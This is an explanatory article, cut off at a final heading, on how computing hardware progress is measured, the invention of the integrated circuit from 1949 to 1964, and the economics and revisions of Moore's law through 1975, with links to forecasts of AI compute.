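# The growth of computing hardware from the 1949 integrated circuit to the 1979 microprocessor, and whether progress is slowing

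## How growth in computing hardware is measured

Since the 1960s, computing hardware has grown mainly because manufacturers have put more and more transistors, which are tiny electronic switches, on a single piece of semiconductor. The German engineer Werner Jacobi filed a patent for an integrated amplifier based on this idea in 1949, before any such product existed. The first commercial microprocessor, a computer's central processor on one chip, appeared in 1971. Motorola's 68000 microprocessor, released in 1979, had about 68,000 transistors, while Nvidia's Rubin, an AI processor from 2026, has 336 billion.

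Whether this growth is now slowing depends on the measure. Density, speed, energy use and cost improved together for much of the period but later stopped doing so, so people who disagree about whether hardware progress is slowing may each be right about the measure they have in mind.

### How a chip works and how factories print it

A transistor either lets current through or blocks it. These two states can stand for one and zero, which is enough for arithmetic. A few transistors wired together form a logic gate, a circuit that combines ones and zeros by a rule such as AND or OR. Fewer than 30 transistors can make a circuit that adds, according to Intel's *The Transistor, Explained* (2024), and a processor contains millions or billions. Earlier machines used vacuum tubes as switches. The ENIAC computer of 1945 had 18,000 tubes. Tubes failed daily, and the machine was out of action about half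 the time.

Nearly all modern chips use one kind of transistor, the MOSFET (metal-oxide-semiconductor field-effect transistor). A strip of silicon called the channel lies between two of its terminals, the source and the drain. A third terminal, the gate, sits above the channel, separated from it by a thin layer of insulating oxide. DoITPoMS's *Metal Oxide Semiconductor Field Effect Transistor (MOSFET)*, a university teaching page, describes the common version, in which the source and drain hold many mobile electrons and the channel holds very few. With no voltage on the gate, current cannot cross the channel. A positive voltage on the gate creates an electric field that reaches through the oxide, pushes positive charge away from the surface of the silicon and draws electrons in. Above a critical voltage, these electrons form a path that lets current flow between source and drain, and the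 path disappears when the voltage is removed.

A real transistor lets a little current, called leakage, through even when it is off. It also uses energy each time it switches, because its gate has to gain or lose electric charge.

An integrated circuit, or chip, consists of many such components and their connections, made together on one piece of semiconductor. Factories print chips by photolithography. They coat a disc of silicon, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive material called photoresist, and a machine projects light onto it through a mask that carries the pattern. *Lithography principles*, by ASML, a Dutch company that builds these machines, compares the equipment to a projector whose optics shrink the pattern and focus it on the wafer. The wafer then moves slightly and the machine prints another copy. ASML says elsewhere that the pattern on the mask is four times larger than the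 one on the chip. The light alters the photoresist, and after development, etching cuts the pattern into the wafer, as the research centre imec explains. Factories repeat the cycle with different masks to build up the transistors and their wiring layer by layer.

One exposure prints every transistor in its field at once, so the cost of the exposure hardly depends on how many transistors the field contains. If engineers reduce the feature size, the width of the smallest lines or gaps they can make, the same exposure prints more transistors and the exposure cost per transistor falls.

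### What "progress" can refer to

The number of transistors per chip is the oldest measure and the subject of Moore's law, the observation that this number doubles at a steady interval. It rises when transistors shrink or when the chip gets bigger. The Wafer Scale Engine 2, which Cerebras introduced in 2020, has 2.6 trillion transistors, almost eight times as many as Nvidia's Rubin, despite an older and coarser manufacturing process. It has more because it is much larger, covering 84 exposure fields on a wafer. Rubin's total includes the transistors on several pieces of silicon in one package.

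Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimetre, so it does not depend on chip size. Halving a transistor's length and width quadruples the density, and shrinking each by about 30 percent doubles it. Manufacturers label each generation, or process node, with a length such as "7 nm", but the label no longer matches a real dimension. *The Node Is Nonsense* (2020), in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, put the density at "7 nm" at about 100 million transistors per square millimetre. *Experts invent a new way to track semiconductor technology*, from the same magazine, describes a proposal to replace the labels with densities, starting with that of logic transistors. The proposed figure counts all the transistors in a vertical stack, so adding a second layer could double it without shrinking any transistors.

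Cost per transistor is the cost of processing a wafer divided by the number of transistors on its working chips. It therefore depends on transistor density, yield (the share of chips that work) and factory operating costs. A denser process lowers the cost per transistor only if the cost of each wafer rises more slowly than the number of transistors on its working chips.

Clock speed is the number of cycles a chip runs through per second, usually given in gigahertz (billions of cycles per second). Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) point out in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* that Moore's law does not cover clock speed. Clock speed does not measure how much work a chip does in each cycle. A chip with twice as many arithmetic units can do twice the work at the same clock speed if the work can be divided into parts that run at the same time, as most of the arithmetic in AI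 can.

Energy per operation is a chip's power divided by the number of operations it performs per second. A current AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to the research institute Epoch AI. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, that is about one picojoule, or a trillionth of a joule, per operation. The less energy each operation uses, the more computing a given power supply and cooling system can support.

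Price-performance is the measure that matters most to someone buying computation. Work is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic on numbers stored with a movable decimal point. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) divides a processor's FLOP per second by its price in inflation-adjusted dollars. Newer AI chips often use shorter, less precise numbers and process more of them per second, which complicates comparisons between generations. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* corrects for this by multiplying peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. The result is still a theoretical peak, and memory, networking and software determine how much of it a real program gets.

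An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose a manufacturer replaces a 100-square-millimetre chip with a new one of the same area. The new chip has twice as many transistors and performs 200 trillion operations per second instead of 100 trillion. It costs $200 to make instead of $100, and sells for $2,000 instead of $1,000.

| Measure | Old chip | New chip | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
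| Transistors per chip | 10 billion | 20 billion | doubled |
| Transistor density | 100 million per mm² | 200 million per mm² | doubled |
| Cost per billion transistors | $10 | $10 | none |
| Clock speed | 2 GHz | 2 GHz | none |
| Energy per operation | 1 picojoule | 0.7 picojoule | down 30% |
| Price-performance (operations per second per dollar) | 100 billion | 100 billion | none |

Density has doubled. A buyer with a fixed budget gets as much computing as before, with a smaller electricity bill for the same work. Each chip runs hotter, at 140 watts instead of 100, because it does twice the work at 70 percent of the energy per operation. If a competitor forces the price down to $1,500, price-performance rises by a third even though the chip is unchanged. Profit margins affect real data in the same way. Epoch AI prices the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves at roughly what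 the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes the price-performance of those chips look better relative to Nvidia's.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Some sources give growth as a percentage per year and others as a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a fraction *g* each year, then after *T* years it has grown by a factor of (1 + *g*)<sup>*T*</sup>. Setting that factor equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives the doubling time:

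*T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

For growth of 41 percent a year, *g* is 0.41, and the doubling time *T* is 0.693 / 0.344, or about two years. At that rate, a quantity doubles five times in a decade, growing by a factor of 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32.

| Growth per year | Factor per year | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.26 | 3 years | 10-fold |
| 41% | 1.41 | 2 years | 32-fold |
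| 100% | 2 | 1 year | 1,024-fold |
| 200% | 3 | 7.6 months | 59,000-fold |
| 400% | 5 | 5.2 months | 9.8 million-fold |

Growth of "5× a year" is an increase of 400 percent a year, though it is often misread as 500 percent. For a measure that grows exponentially, "slowing" means that the doubling time gets longer, though the measure may still rise quickly. If a doubling takes three years instead of two, the measure grows 10-fold in a decade instead of 32-fold.

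The formula can also be used to calculate the doubling time from two transistor counts. Rubin has about 4.9 million times as many transistors as the 68000, which amounts to 22 doublings in 47 years, or one every 2.1 years. Counting only half of Rubin's transistors, because it joins two main pieces of silicon, changes the result only to 2.2 years. A marked slowdown in the last few years would also barely change such a long average, so it is a poor guide to the present.

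### Why forecasters of AI ask

AI systems have generally improved as developers used more computing to train them, so forecasts of AI often begin with a forecast of computing. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* multiplies the money that developers invest by the FLOP each dollar buys and calls the result "physical FLOP". It then multiplies by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, meaning the reduction in the computing a method needs to reach a fixed result. The product is effective compute:

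effective compute = spending × price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of automation, gives a price of about $30,000 for an H100, an Nvidia AI chip that can perform around 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. This is 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP per year, or 10<sup>18</sup> per dollar, excluding the costs of power, cooling and networking. A million dollars' worth of chips would therefore perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a year. If algorithms had improved threefold since the chosen starting year, this would count as 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> effective FLOP, because a developer using the old algorithms would have needed that many to get the same result.

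An older case gives a rough check that the factors multiply. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that training a program to classify images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold fall. They also report that the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, which gives a factor of 4 over the period. Better algorithms halved the computing needed for this task every nine months, which gives a factor of about 40. Multiplying the two gives a fall of about 160-fold, close to the reported figure. Researchers also work backwards from falling prices to measure progress in algorithms. *The Price of Progress* (2025) takes the yearly fall in the price of reaching a given test score and divides out the part due to cheaper hardware.

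Since the factors multiply, faster growth in one can make up for slower growth in another. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in training costs at 3.5× a year and in chip price-performance at 1.49×. For algorithms, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a rate of about 3× a year. The product is close to 16× a year, a doubling every 3.0 months. If price-performance stopped improving, the doubling time would lengthen to 3.5 months. But that assumes spending keeps more than tripling every year, which it cannot do indefinitely. With flat spending, the doubling time would be 5.6 months, or 7.6 if price-performance also stopped improving. Over the longer history of computing, however, Douglas and Verstyuk find that the total stock of computing power grew almost entirely because the price of each FLOP per second fell, while investment rose much more modestly.

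A better algorithm can raise the output of every chip already in use, as GATE assumes, while a better chip helps only those who buy it. Gains from hardware and algorithms are also not fully independent. Some improvements in software save more computing in large training runs than in small ones, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. A slowdown in hardware that limited the size of training runs could therefore also reduce the measured gains from algorithms, which would then offset less of the slowdown than multiplying the two factors suggests.

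Forecasts of AI rely partly on the claim that hardware progress is slowing because circuits are approaching physical limits. CSET's *AI Chips*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described the most advanced transistors as "only a few atoms wide" and concluded that density was taking longer to double. *The Node Is Nonsense* acknowledges that one nanometre is barely the width of five silicon atoms, but argues that this does not mean gains in processing power are about to end. CSET's conclusion is about density, whereas the formula for effective compute uses price-performance, and the hypothetical chip above shows that neither can be inferred from the other.

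The other claim is that better algorithms keep reducing the computing a task needs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates for large language models, one of them a guess by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. They imply that the computing needed for a fixed result halves every six to eight months. All three describe past gains, so a forecast based on them assumes that the halving will continue.

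## The first integrated circuits, 1949 to 1964

In the 1950s transistors began to replace vacuum tubes, but workers still had to solder every transistor into its circuit by hand, along with resistors, which limit current, and capacitors, which store charge. According to the Los Angeles Times (2000), this work raised costs, delayed production and introduced "countless potential failure points". Engineers called the problem the tyranny of numbers.

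If each soldered joint has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given month, a machine with 1,000 joints has a 99 percent chance of getting through the month without a joint failure, but one with 100,000 joints has only a 37 percent chance. More reliable transistors do not change these odds. By the late 1950s manufacturers had made individual components about as reliable as they could, but the joints had hardly improved.

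One solution was to make the components and their connections together. Jack Morton ran transistor manufacturing at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. In a 1949 internal report, he imagined that a factory might print the components and connections in one continuous process, but added, "We do not know the technology of doing these things."

### Jacobi's amplifier

Werner Jacobi filed a patent application for a "semiconductor amplifier" on 15 April 1949, on behalf of the German company Siemens & Halske. Bell Labs had built the first working transistor less than two years earlier. Russer's *Neue physikalische Technologien für Bauelemente und System-Ideen* quotes the patent's first claim, which covers an amplifier in which several sets of electrodes sit on one semiconductor and work in different stages of the circuit. Jacobi's drawing has five transistors on a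 common base, arranged as a three-stage amplifier, so that each stage strengthens the signal from the one before. Two of them match the output of one stage to the input of the next. Jacobi suggested small, cheap hearing aids as a typical use.

The first claim covers only the transistors, not resistors or capacitors. The transistors also shared one active area and were not isolated from each other, according to *Who Invented the IC?* (Laws, 2014), a history by a curator at the Computer History Museum in California. This arrangement can work in an amplifier designed for it, but most circuits need their transistors to operate independently.

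Jacobi's design also relied on the point-contact transistor, the original Bell Labs type. In these transistors, two fine wires press on a piece of semiconductor. Workers had to position the wires under a microscope, and handling could make them slip, according to the Rider Institute's *Advanced Creations in Electrical Engineering* (2025), in its account of the physicist Kurt Lehovec's work. The design's five transistors would have needed ten such wires. Siemens never sold the amplifier, probably because it was so difficult to make, and Russer reports that the patent remained largely unknown.

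The Rider Institute thinks it "quite likely" that Jacobi drew on wartime experiments, because many German inventors patented wartime work when the patent office reopened in 1949. It has no record of any such experiments by Jacobi, so this is a guess.

### Dummer's proposal and the single-purpose devices

Geoffrey Dummer, a manager at a British government radar laboratory, described a more complete idea at a conference in Washington in May 1952. He envisaged "electronic equipment in a solid block with no connecting wires". The block would consist of layers that insulate, conduct, rectify (pass current in one direction only) and amplify, and engineers would connect the parts by cutting away areas of the layers (Lojek 2007, *History of Semiconductor Engineering*). Dummer had no process for making one. The British defence ministry rejected a 1956 prototype because it cost more and performed worse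 than separate components. A year later Dummer described a silicon chip of about 3 by 10 millimetres with four transistors, but it still used loose wires.

Other laboratories got further by choosing circuits that did not need isolation. In 1953 Harwick Johnson of the American company RCA filed a patent for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steadily alternating signal. It was a strip of semiconductor with a transistor at one end, and the rest of the strip served as the resistors and capacitors. In 1955 a group under Ian Ross at Bell Labs made a chip that could count to four, for use in telephone equipment. It replaced eight transistors and dozens of other components. IBM built a similar counter.

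Each of these devices did one job, because its function came from the physical structure of the whole chip. A different function required inventing a different structure. As the Computer History Museum's *1958* points out, none of these devices therefore solved the problem of building a general-purpose system.

### Kilby: every component from semiconductor

Jack Kilby joined Texas Instruments, a semiconductor manufacturer in Dallas, in May 1958. He was too new to qualify for the summer holiday, so he spent it in a nearly empty laboratory, where he concluded that a circuit could be made entirely of semiconductor. The magazine Invention & Technology quotes his later explanation that resistors and capacitors could be made from the same material as transistors.

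This works because engineers can change how a semiconductor conducts by adding traces of other elements. Phosphorus gives silicon extra mobile electrons, making it n-type, while boron leaves it short of electrons, making it p-type. The boundary between the two, called a p–n junction, conducts current easily in one direction and hardly at all in the other. A junction that is blocking current holds charge on either side, so it can serve as a capacitor. A plain strip of semiconductor can serve as a resistor. The transistors of the time, called bipolar transistors, had three layers, either n-p-n or p-n-p, and a small current into the middle layer controlled a larger one through all three.

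Kilby first tested the idea with separate semiconductor parts. On 12 September 1958, he demonstrated an oscillator made from a sliver of germanium, another semiconductor. According to the University of Southampton, it had one transistor, one capacitor and three resistors. *The 'Big bang' of microelectronics*, from the German patent office (DPMA), calls it a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, though both museum accounts describe an oscillator. Kilby's circuit closely resembled Johnson's, but according to Laws, Kilby made each component a distinct element within the semiconductor, so designers could connect the elements in any way.

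Technicians connected the components by hand with fine gold wires, so the tyranny of numbers remained on a smaller scale. In March 1960 Texas Instruments introduced its first commercial integrated circuit, the Type 502 flip-flop, with two transistors, four diodes (components that pass current in one direction only), six resistors and two capacitors. It cost $450, and the company shipped only a few dozen, for customers to evaluate.

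### Hoerni and Noyce: flat transistors and printed wiring

Fairchild Semiconductor, a California company that eight scientists had founded in 1957, solved the wiring problem. Many transistors of the time were "mesa" transistors, named after the flat-topped hills they resembled. Engineers etched away the semiconductor around each one, which left the edges of its junctions exposed to contamination. Fairchild wanted more reliable transistors for Minuteman, an American nuclear missile. Fairchild co-founder Jean Hoerni proposed leaving the surface flat and keeping it covered with silicon dioxide, a glassy insulator that forms when hot silicon is exposed to oxygen or steam.

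Hoerni's planar process, with the metal wiring that another co-founder, Robert Noyce, added, runs as follows:

1. Workers heat a silicon wafer to grow a layer of oxide on it.
2. They use photolithography to open small windows in the oxide.
3. They expose the hot wafer to an impurity such as boron, which enters the silicon only through the windows. It also spreads a little sideways, so the edge of the new p–n junction ends up underneath the oxide, where dirt cannot reach it.
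4. They grow more oxide and repeat the cycle with smaller windows and a different impurity, which produces the layers of a transistor.
5. They open windows for the electrical contacts, coat the wafer with aluminium and etch away everything except the lines that connect the components.

Step 4 seemed impossible at first, because experiments at Bell Labs had suggested that phosphorus would pass through the oxide. Hoerni's colleague Chih-Tang Sah pointed out that those experiments had used a thin layer and that a thick one would stop the phosphorus. Hoerni had a working transistor by 12 March 1959, and Fairchild filed a patent application on 1 May. Hoerni called planar structures "the natural first step in any integrated approach" in a 1960 paper quoted in The Chip Letter's *The Invention of the Integrated Circuit*.

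In a notebook entry of 23 January 1959, Noyce had already proposed making several devices on one piece of silicon and connecting them during manufacture. The oxide that protected the transistors would also insulate the metal lines from the silicon below. His colleagues thought the idea obvious, but it allowed a single exposure to print all the connections on a chip, replacing the hand wiring that had made Kilby's circuits impractical.

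### Lehovec: keeping neighbours apart

Transistors on the same piece of silicon can still disturb each other, because current can flow between them through the silicon. In late 1958 Lehovec, then at the component maker Sprague Electric, attended a workshop at Princeton where Torkel Wallmark of RCA listed this among the obstacles to integrated circuits. On the drive home, Lehovec thought of putting p–n junctions between the components. A strip of p-type silicon between two n-type regions forms two junctions that face opposite ways, so whichever direction current would flow between the regions, one of them blocks it.

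Sprague's management was not interested, and its patent attorney claimed to be too busy to file, so Lehovec wrote the application himself and mailed it in April 1959. Texas Instruments later challenged the patent, arguing that Kilby had already solved the problem, but lost because Kilby's earlier patent did not mention isolation.

Noyce independently proposed isolating components with junctions, but the Patent Office rejected the first version of his application because it already had Lehovec's application. The difference between their methods mattered for growth. Lehovec formed the regions one after another while pulling a crystal from molten semiconductor, so they lay in a single row. He still joined them with gold wires. Noyce planned to form the regions through windows in the oxide, so they could go anywhere on the surface of a wafer.

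Another Fairchild co-founder, Jay Last, led the group that turned these ideas into a chip. On 26 May 1960 the group produced a flip-flop with four transistors and five resistors. To isolate the components, it glued the wafer face down on glass, etched grooves through it from the back and covered the back with epoxy resin. A second version used p–n junctions for isolation instead, and worked when the group tested it on 27 September 1960. Fairchild's head of marketing thought the project was a waste of money and wanted to end it.

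### Which was the first integrated circuit?

| Circuit | Date | Components in the semiconductor | Isolation | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobi's amplifier | April 1949 (patent filing) | 5 transistors | none | wire contacts |
| Johnson's oscillator | May 1953 (patent filing) | transistor, resistors, capacitors | not needed | through the semiconductor |
| Kilby's oscillator | September 1958 | transistor, resistors, capacitor | shapes cut in the germanium | gold wires |
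| Fairchild flip-flop, first version | May 1960 | 4 transistors, 5 resistors | etched grooves | printed metal |
| Fairchild flip-flop, second version | September 1960 | 4 transistors, 5 resistors | p–n junctions | printed metal |

Jacobi's amplifier was the first integrated circuit, at least on paper, if several transistors on one semiconductor are enough. Lojek favours Johnson, whose patent was the first known to Lojek that combined different kinds of component in one piece of material. Kilby has the best claim if the circuit also had to work and the method had to suit many kinds of circuit. IEEE Spectrum's *July 1958* credits Kilby with the "monolithic idea", meaning a whole circuit in one piece of semiconductor, but Russer classes Kilby's device as a hybrid because external wires joined its parts. The labels differ because the first describes Kilby's idea and the second describes the device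 as built.

Fairchild's chip of September 1960 is the first integrated circuit by the usual modern definition, since technicians wired Kilby's by hand and the grooves in Fairchild's May version cut the silicon apart. It is also the closest ancestor of later chips. Even Kilby's own company, Texas Instruments, replaced his wires with printed metal and adopted planar technology for its next series.

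The courts took years to rule for Noyce over Kilby, and by then their companies had agreed to license each other's patents. In the early 1960s a Time-Life book credited Kilby, Lehovec, Noyce and Hoerni together, but later accounts usually named only Kilby and Noyce. Kilby received a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2000, ten years after Noyce's death, and said he was certain the two would have shared it if Noyce had lived. Noyce thought that if Fairchild had not made the invention, someone else would have very soon.

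### The first buyers

Early chips were expensive partly because yield was low, and at first only military and space programmes had strong reasons to pay for them. In October 1961 Texas Instruments delivered a demonstration computer to the US Air Force with 587 chips that replaced about 8,500 separate components, or roughly 14 per chip. The computer took up little more than 100 cubic centimetres. The company then won a contract to supply planar chips for Minuteman.

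Fairchild began selling its flip-flop in March 1961 and added five more circuits in October. One was a logic gate used in the guidance computer of the Apollo spacecraft, and Apollo was the largest single consumer of integrated circuits between 1961 and 1965. Each guidance computer used about 5,000 chips. The price per chip fell from $1,000 to between $20 and $30 during the programme, which would have cut the cost of one computer's chips from about $5 million to between $100,000 and $150,000.

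All these chips used bipolar transistors. Martin Atalla and Dawon Kahng had built the first MOSFET at Bell Labs in 1959, and Russer credits it with making much denser chips possible because it uses little power and engineers can keep shrinking it. It also needs no separate isolation, since the junctions around its source and drain block current to neighbouring transistors. RCA made an experimental chip with 16 MOSFETs in 1962. In 1964 a small company, General Microelectronics, introduced the first commercial MOSFET chip, a shift register, which passes bits along a chain of storage cells. Robert Norman, who had designed the circuit for Fairchild's four-transistor flip-flop, also designed this chip, which had 120 transistors.

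## Moore's forecast and the economics behind it, 1965 to 1975

In 1965 an integrated circuit usually cost more than the same circuit built from separate components (transistors, resistors, diodes and capacitors), and many engineers preferred to buy transistors and design their own circuits. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Fairchild Semiconductor and head of its research laboratory, wanted to persuade them that chips would become the cheaper choice. For its 35th anniversary issue, the trade magazine *Electronics* asked him to forecast the industry's next ten years. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) predicted that by 1975 the cost per component would be lowest on a chip with 65,000 components.

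Moore (2006) wrote in *Moore's Law at 40* that Moore's law "is really about economics", though people usually describe it as a statement about technology. His 1965 article concerned the number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each component.

### The cost curve

Packaging and handling a chip costs about the same however few components it contains, so adding components spreads that cost. Moore found that for simple circuits, the cost per component was almost inversely proportional to the number of components. But a bigger circuit is more likely to contain a flaw, so yield drops, and past a certain point the wasted silicon costs more than spreading the packaging cost saves. Moore put the number of components that minimized the cost of each at about 50 per chip in 1965, up from about ten three years earlier.

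Moore gave no formula for yield, but a simple model reproduces the shape of his curve. Suppose that defects fall on a wafer at random, with an average of *D* per square millimetre, and that a single defect ruins a chip. A chip of area *A* then has *A* × *D* defects on average, and the probability that it has none is

*Y* = exp(−*A* × *D*)

Doubling the area squares the yield, so a yield of 50 percent becomes 25 percent.

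Now suppose that a factory pays for the silicon in every chip, good or bad, but packages only the chips that work. If each of *N* components takes up an area *a*, the chip's area is *a* × *N*. With *P* for the cost of a package and *s* for the cost of processing a square millimetre of wafer,

cost per component = *P* / *N* + *s* × *a* × exp(*a* × *N* × *D*)

The first term is the component's share of the package cost, which falls as *N* rises. The second term, which rises with *N*, is the cost of the component's silicon, including the silicon lost in failed chips. The table uses invented figures: a package costs $1.50, processing costs 10 cents per square millimetre, each component takes up 0.02 square millimetres, and there are two defects per square millimetre.

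| Components | Chip area | Yield | Package, per component | Silicon, per component | Total, per component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 mm² | 67% | 15.0¢ | 0.3¢ | 15.3¢ |
| 25 | 0.5 mm² | 37% | 6.0¢ | 0.5¢ | 6.5¢ |
| 50 | 1.0 mm² | 14% | 3.0¢ | 1.5¢ | 4.5¢ |
| 75 | 1.5 mm² | 5% | 2.0¢ | 4.0¢ | 6.0¢ |
| 100 | 2.0 mm² | 1.8% | 1.5¢ | 10.9¢ | 12.4¢ |

The cost per component here is lowest at 50 components. Going from 50 to 100 saves 1.5 cents per component on the package but adds more than 9 cents for silicon.

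Better manufacturing raises the cheapest count and lowers the cost. If the factory halves the number of defects, the cheapest count rises to about 84 and the cost there falls to 2.9 cents. If it instead halves the length and width of every component, the cheapest count rises to about 200 and the cost falls to 1.1 cents. The second result assumes that the density of fatal defects stays the same, but it may rise, because a speck too small to harm a large component can ruin a small one.

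The same model helps explain why some of Moore's contemporaries thought large chips were impossible. Factories then made transistors with yields of 10 to 20 percent. Critics calculated the yield of an eight-transistor chip as 0.2 to the eighth power, or fewer than three working chips in a million. The exponential model also multiplies one probability per component, but in the example each component has a 96 percent chance of escaping defects, so all eight have a 73 percent chance. The critics had assumed that a transistor on a chip would fail as often as one made separately. According to Moore, ordinary integrated circuits had yields comparable to those of individual devices by 1965, which would have been impossible if the critics' calculation were right.

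Moore saw no fundamental obstacle to a yield of 100 percent. He thought reaching it would take only engineering effort, which companies were not yet making because packages cost so much more than the silicon inside them.

### From 64 components to 65,000

Moore based his forecast on little data. The Computer History Museum's *1965* describes an internal Fairchild paper in which he drew a line through five points, for 1959 to 1964. The published graph ran to 1965. It started with Fairchild's planar transistor of 1959, a single component rather than an integrated circuit. The roboticist Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, reads the other points as 8, 16, 32 and 64 components for 1962 to 1965. The last point was a chip with about 60 components, still in Fairchild's laboratory and not yet released.

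These points showed the most complex chips, whereas the forecast was about the number of components per chip at which each component cost least. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, explained that the two were connected because costs rise so steeply beyond that number that no company would sell a much more complex chip. However, the points may not have included every company's most complex chips. General Microelectronics' 1964 shift register already had about twice as many transistors as Fairchild's 1965 chip had components.

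The number of components per chip had doubled every year, and Moore projected that it would keep doubling for ten more years, from 64 in 1965 to about 65,000 in 1975. He also estimated from his cost curves that in 1970 the cost per component would be lowest on chips with about 1,000 components, at a tenth of the 1965 cost. Annual doubling gives about 2,000 for 1970, so his two methods agreed only roughly. He later said he had not expected much precision.

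Moore's forecast could be met without shrinking components. Engineers could already place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, which allowed 250,000 components per square inch. The 65,000 he forecast would fit in about a quarter of a square inch, and wafers were already at least an inch across. Moore did not expect heat to prevent this, because a chip is flat and every component is close to a surface that can be cooled. He also noted that shrinking the components would allow higher speeds at the same power per unit area, an early form of the idea behind Dennard scaling.

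Other forecasts from the period show how uncertain the industry's future was. At a conference in 1964, Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments predicted that the industry would make 750 million logic gates a year in about a decade. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted 250,000 gates on a single wafer, and Lester Hogan of Motorola predicted that a finished wafer would cost $10. Moore pointed out that, together, these figures meant the entire industry could make its yearly output from 3,000 wafers for $30,000. At the time, Moore found Haggerty the most perceptive and Knowles ridiculous, but the industry achieved what Knowles predicted, and Haggerty's figure was far too low.

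By 1975 the most complex chip on Moore's graph was a charge-coupled device (CCD) memory that stored 16,384 bits. A CCD holds information as packets of charge and passes them along a row of gates. Moore counted two components per bit, or about 32,000 in all, which was half the number he had forecast. The number of components per chip had doubled nine times in ten years instead of ten times, or once every 13 months.

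The fit looks better than it was, because Moore plotted only chips near the limit of what factories could make. Mollick (2006), a history of the law, points out that Moore's 1975 graph has no chips from between 1965 and 1968. Moore explained in 1979 that hardly any product from those years came close to the limit. Mollick concludes that including them would have made the graph look much less regular, since they would have fallen below the line. In 1977 Robert Noyce, by then Moore's partner at Intel, reprinted the graph in two popular magazine articles with a caption that no longer mentioned "complex" circuits. Readers could easily take it to show that chips in general had grown steadily for almost 20 years.

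### Why the doubling time changed in 1975

Moore left Fairchild in 1968 to found Intel with Noyce. In the conference paper *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) divided the growth into three factors and asked whether each could continue.

| Source of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Factor | Doublings | Moore's outlook in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 | no change in the trend |
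| Finer lines and spaces | 32 | 5.0 | no change in the trend |
| "Circuit and device cleverness" | about 100 | 6.7 | at most another factor of 4 |
| All three | about 65,000 | 16 | a doubling every two years by 1980 |

Factories had reduced defects, so they could make larger chips at an acceptable yield. Line widths had shrunk from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975, and Moore expected no basic problems until they reached one micrometre or less.

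Moore attributed the rest of the growth to cleverness. Engineers had found ways to isolate components in less room, and chips made from MOSFETs allowed tighter packing, so more of the surface went to components and less to wiring and isolation. Cleverness was the largest of the three factors, but Moore had calculated it as a remainder. Annual doubling implied growth of about 65,000-fold, and chip size and line width explained only 640-fold, which left a factor of about 100. If he had used the 32,000 components of the real chip, the remainder would have been about 50.

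Designers were running out of clever ways to increase density because these consisted of removing wasted space on the chip, and CCD memories had almost none left. Their gates sat as close together as the process allowed, and the components in the array needed no separate contacts.

Without cleverness, the other two factors give 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months. Moore thought the data too rough for such precision, so he attributed half of the growth to cleverness and announced a doubling every two years. He delayed the start of this slower rate because Intel was developing CCD memories with 64,000 and 256,000 bits, which he expected to keep the component count doubling annually for a while.

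Those CCD memories never reached the market. Engineers discovered that alpha particles from the packaging material could erase stored bits, and CCDs were especially vulnerable. The slowdown therefore began at once instead of around 1980. Moore had the new rate about right but got its starting date wrong because, as he later put it, "I knew too much". He also found that growth since 1975 had followed the combined trend in chip size and line width more closely than his rounded figure. Growth from 32,000 components in 1975 to the 64-million-transistor memory chip he expected in 1995 or 1996 requires 11 doublings, or one about every 22 months.

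### Where "18 months" comes from

The most widely quoted version of Moore's law is a doubling every 18 months. In Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, Moore said he "never said 18 months". The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes him attributing the figure to Dave House, a colleague at Intel. House had reasoned that transistor counts doubled every two years and that transistors were also getting faster, so computer performance would double every 18 months. Performance would then grow 59 percent a year while transistor counts grew 41 percent, so faster transistors would have to add about 12 percent a year.

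This account rests on Moore's memory, and he introduced it with "I think". None of the authors Mollick spoke to could trace the number to its source. It may instead have come from memory chips. Manufacturers usually quadrupled a memory chip's capacity with each generation, and quadrupling every three years is the same as doubling every 18 months. Brenner complained in a letter to Physics Today, *More on Moore's Law*, about an article that described a graph of Intel processors as showing a doubling every 18 months. The line on the graph actually doubled about every 26 months.

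Much of the confusion comes from applying one name to different quantities:

| What doubles | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Components per chip at the lowest cost each (Moore, 1965) | 1 year | 1,024-fold |
| Components on the most complex chips (Moore, 1975) | 2 years | 32-fold |
| Computer performance (attributed to House) | 18 months | 102-fold |
| Transistor density of memory chips, late 1970s to mid-1990s | 26 months | 25-fold |

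The last row shows the growth Mollick measured in 43 memory chips. It is slower than the growth in components per chip, partly because it excludes increases in chip area. Mollick argues that Moore's law has seemed so accurate because people kept redefining it as the industry changed. A forecaster who relies on a claim that chips have "kept up with Moore's law" may therefore be off by a factor of three or four after a decade, depending on which version the claim refers to.

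### A finding or a target?

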